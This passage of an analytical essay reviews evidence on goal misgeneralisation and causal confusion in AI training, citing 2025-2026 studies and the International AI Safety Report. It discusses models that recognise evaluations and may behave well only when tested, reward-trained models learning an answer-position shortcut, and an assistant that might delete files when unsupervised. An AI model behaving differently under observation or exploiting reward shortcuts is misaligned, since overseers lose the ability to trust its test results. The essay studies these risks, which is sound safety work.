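The most important disagreement was about what happens after pretraining. Further training through interaction might teach a model the effects of its own actions. But if developers only train it further on fixed data from new conditions, it may learn just the correlations that hold under those conditions. The proponents considered this the most uncertain part of their argument.

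*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* raises a different objection, that the issue concerns capabilities more than alignment. This seems right for a model that merely makes poor predictions, but less convincing for one that is confused about what earns reward, because such a model can be very capable and still pursue the wrong goal.

### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

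Recent evidence partly supports each side. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained policies for 3D video games on more than 8,300 hours of human play. They first showed on a simple problem that more data and a deeper network made the policy more causal for some types of causal reasoning. They then found a similar trend in policies with up to 1.2 billion parameters. This favours the view that scale helps, even with behavioural cloning from fixed records.

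Two studies of language models are less encouraging. *CAT* (2025) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters to judge cancer risk from descriptions that included irrelevant factors correlated with the true causes. With a small dataset, the model did no better than chance. With a medium one, it reached 90 percent accuracy on similar cases but did poorly on cases where the correlation was broken. With a large one, it still attended about as much to irrelevant words as to causal ones. Attention is only a rough indicator of what a model relies on, but here it gives no sign that extra data alone solved the problem.

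*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tests when language models can learn the direction of cause and effect from data about interventions. In one training condition, competing evidence suppressed this learning. A model with 25 million parameters got the direction backwards in 19 of 50 artificial worlds, and a model forty times larger did so in 14 of the 44 worlds for which it gave valid answers. In the control condition, the larger model got the direction backwards in only 3 of 50. The error rate with competing evidence was similar at both sizes, but the two models mostly failed in different worlds. Both models are small by current standards, and the trend might change at larger sizes.

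Later training can reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) followed models during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It estimated this reliance by comparing accuracy on a set of maths problems with accuracy on an altered version. For one model, the relative drop in accuracy on the altered version shrank from 39 percent to about 17 percent over 2,000 training steps.

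The models that learned to choose A were also trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers, and in their case the training created the shortcut. So this kind of training doesn't remove confusion by itself. It probably helps when the shortcut sometimes gets less reward than solving the problem, and it can do harm when the two always get the same reward. The 2022 argument therefore seems right that data from the wrong conditions can leave confusion in place, but too pessimistic if it means that scale never helps.

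### Consequences for alignment, and the objections to them

High accuracy on held-out data doesn't show that a reward model or a policy has learned what was intended if those data share the training data's correlations. If the researchers had tested their biased models on new questions with the correct answer still always at A, a model that chose A 99 percent of the time would have scored about 99 percent. Reward models have the same problem, even when they are trained with the causal methods described earlier.

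The best objection is that no finite test can certify anything, and that developers test their systems under many conditions before release. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose capabilities fail along with its goal. This is persuasive for frequent, visible faults, but less so when the capabilities survive, as they did in the biased maths models, which still reasoned correctly.

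According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. The rules "behave well" and "behave well when tested" predict the same results on every test that a model recognises, so running more of those tests can't separate them, just as more walks to cell 21 couldn't separate the coin from the right end of the corridor. Tests that the model can't distinguish from real use could separate them, as could monitoring after release.

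The preferences people expressed in past situations also don't determine what they would want in new ones. Suppose people train an assistant by comparing its replies, and they always prefer that it ask before deleting files. If a person was present in every example, "always ask" and "ask when someone is present" fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons are correct, but they include no case in which the assistant works overnight on its own.

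People also face new situations with only past guidance, and a sensible employee wouldn't start deleting files at night. A model that has read a vast amount of human writing may fill the gap just as sensibly. This is a strong objection, because mathematical ambiguity often has an obvious practical answer. But it relies on the model's inductive biases, which we can't check using the old comparisons. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that goal misgeneralization may explain why users can manipulate AI systems into complying with harmful requests. If so, training on some requests has not reliably taught these systems how to handle others. Collecting judgements about unsupervised work would take little effort compared with the damage a wrong guess could do.

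Finally, a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended goal. The strongest objection concerns the evidence. The 2023 review noted that known examples often involved test conditions very different from training and did not conclusively show that the failure would arise in a harmful way. It also quoted a researcher who said that some of the language-model examples might be specification gaming or capability failure, and that classifying them sometimes requires judgement. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the 2022 example of the agent that ignored the coin.

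The maths experiment partly answers this objection. It shows that ordinary language models can learn the wrong rule from a reward that is right every time, and that the rule can affect unrelated tasks. But the researchers planted the correlation, so we can't infer from their results how often real training data contain one as strong.

Developers could investigate this by training a simple model to use only surface features, such as position, length or formatting, to predict which answers earn reward. On the biased maths questions, position would predict the reward perfectly. If the simple model also predicted reward well on real training data, developers could identify features to vary before training the language model, but they would miss any feature they hadn't thought to include.
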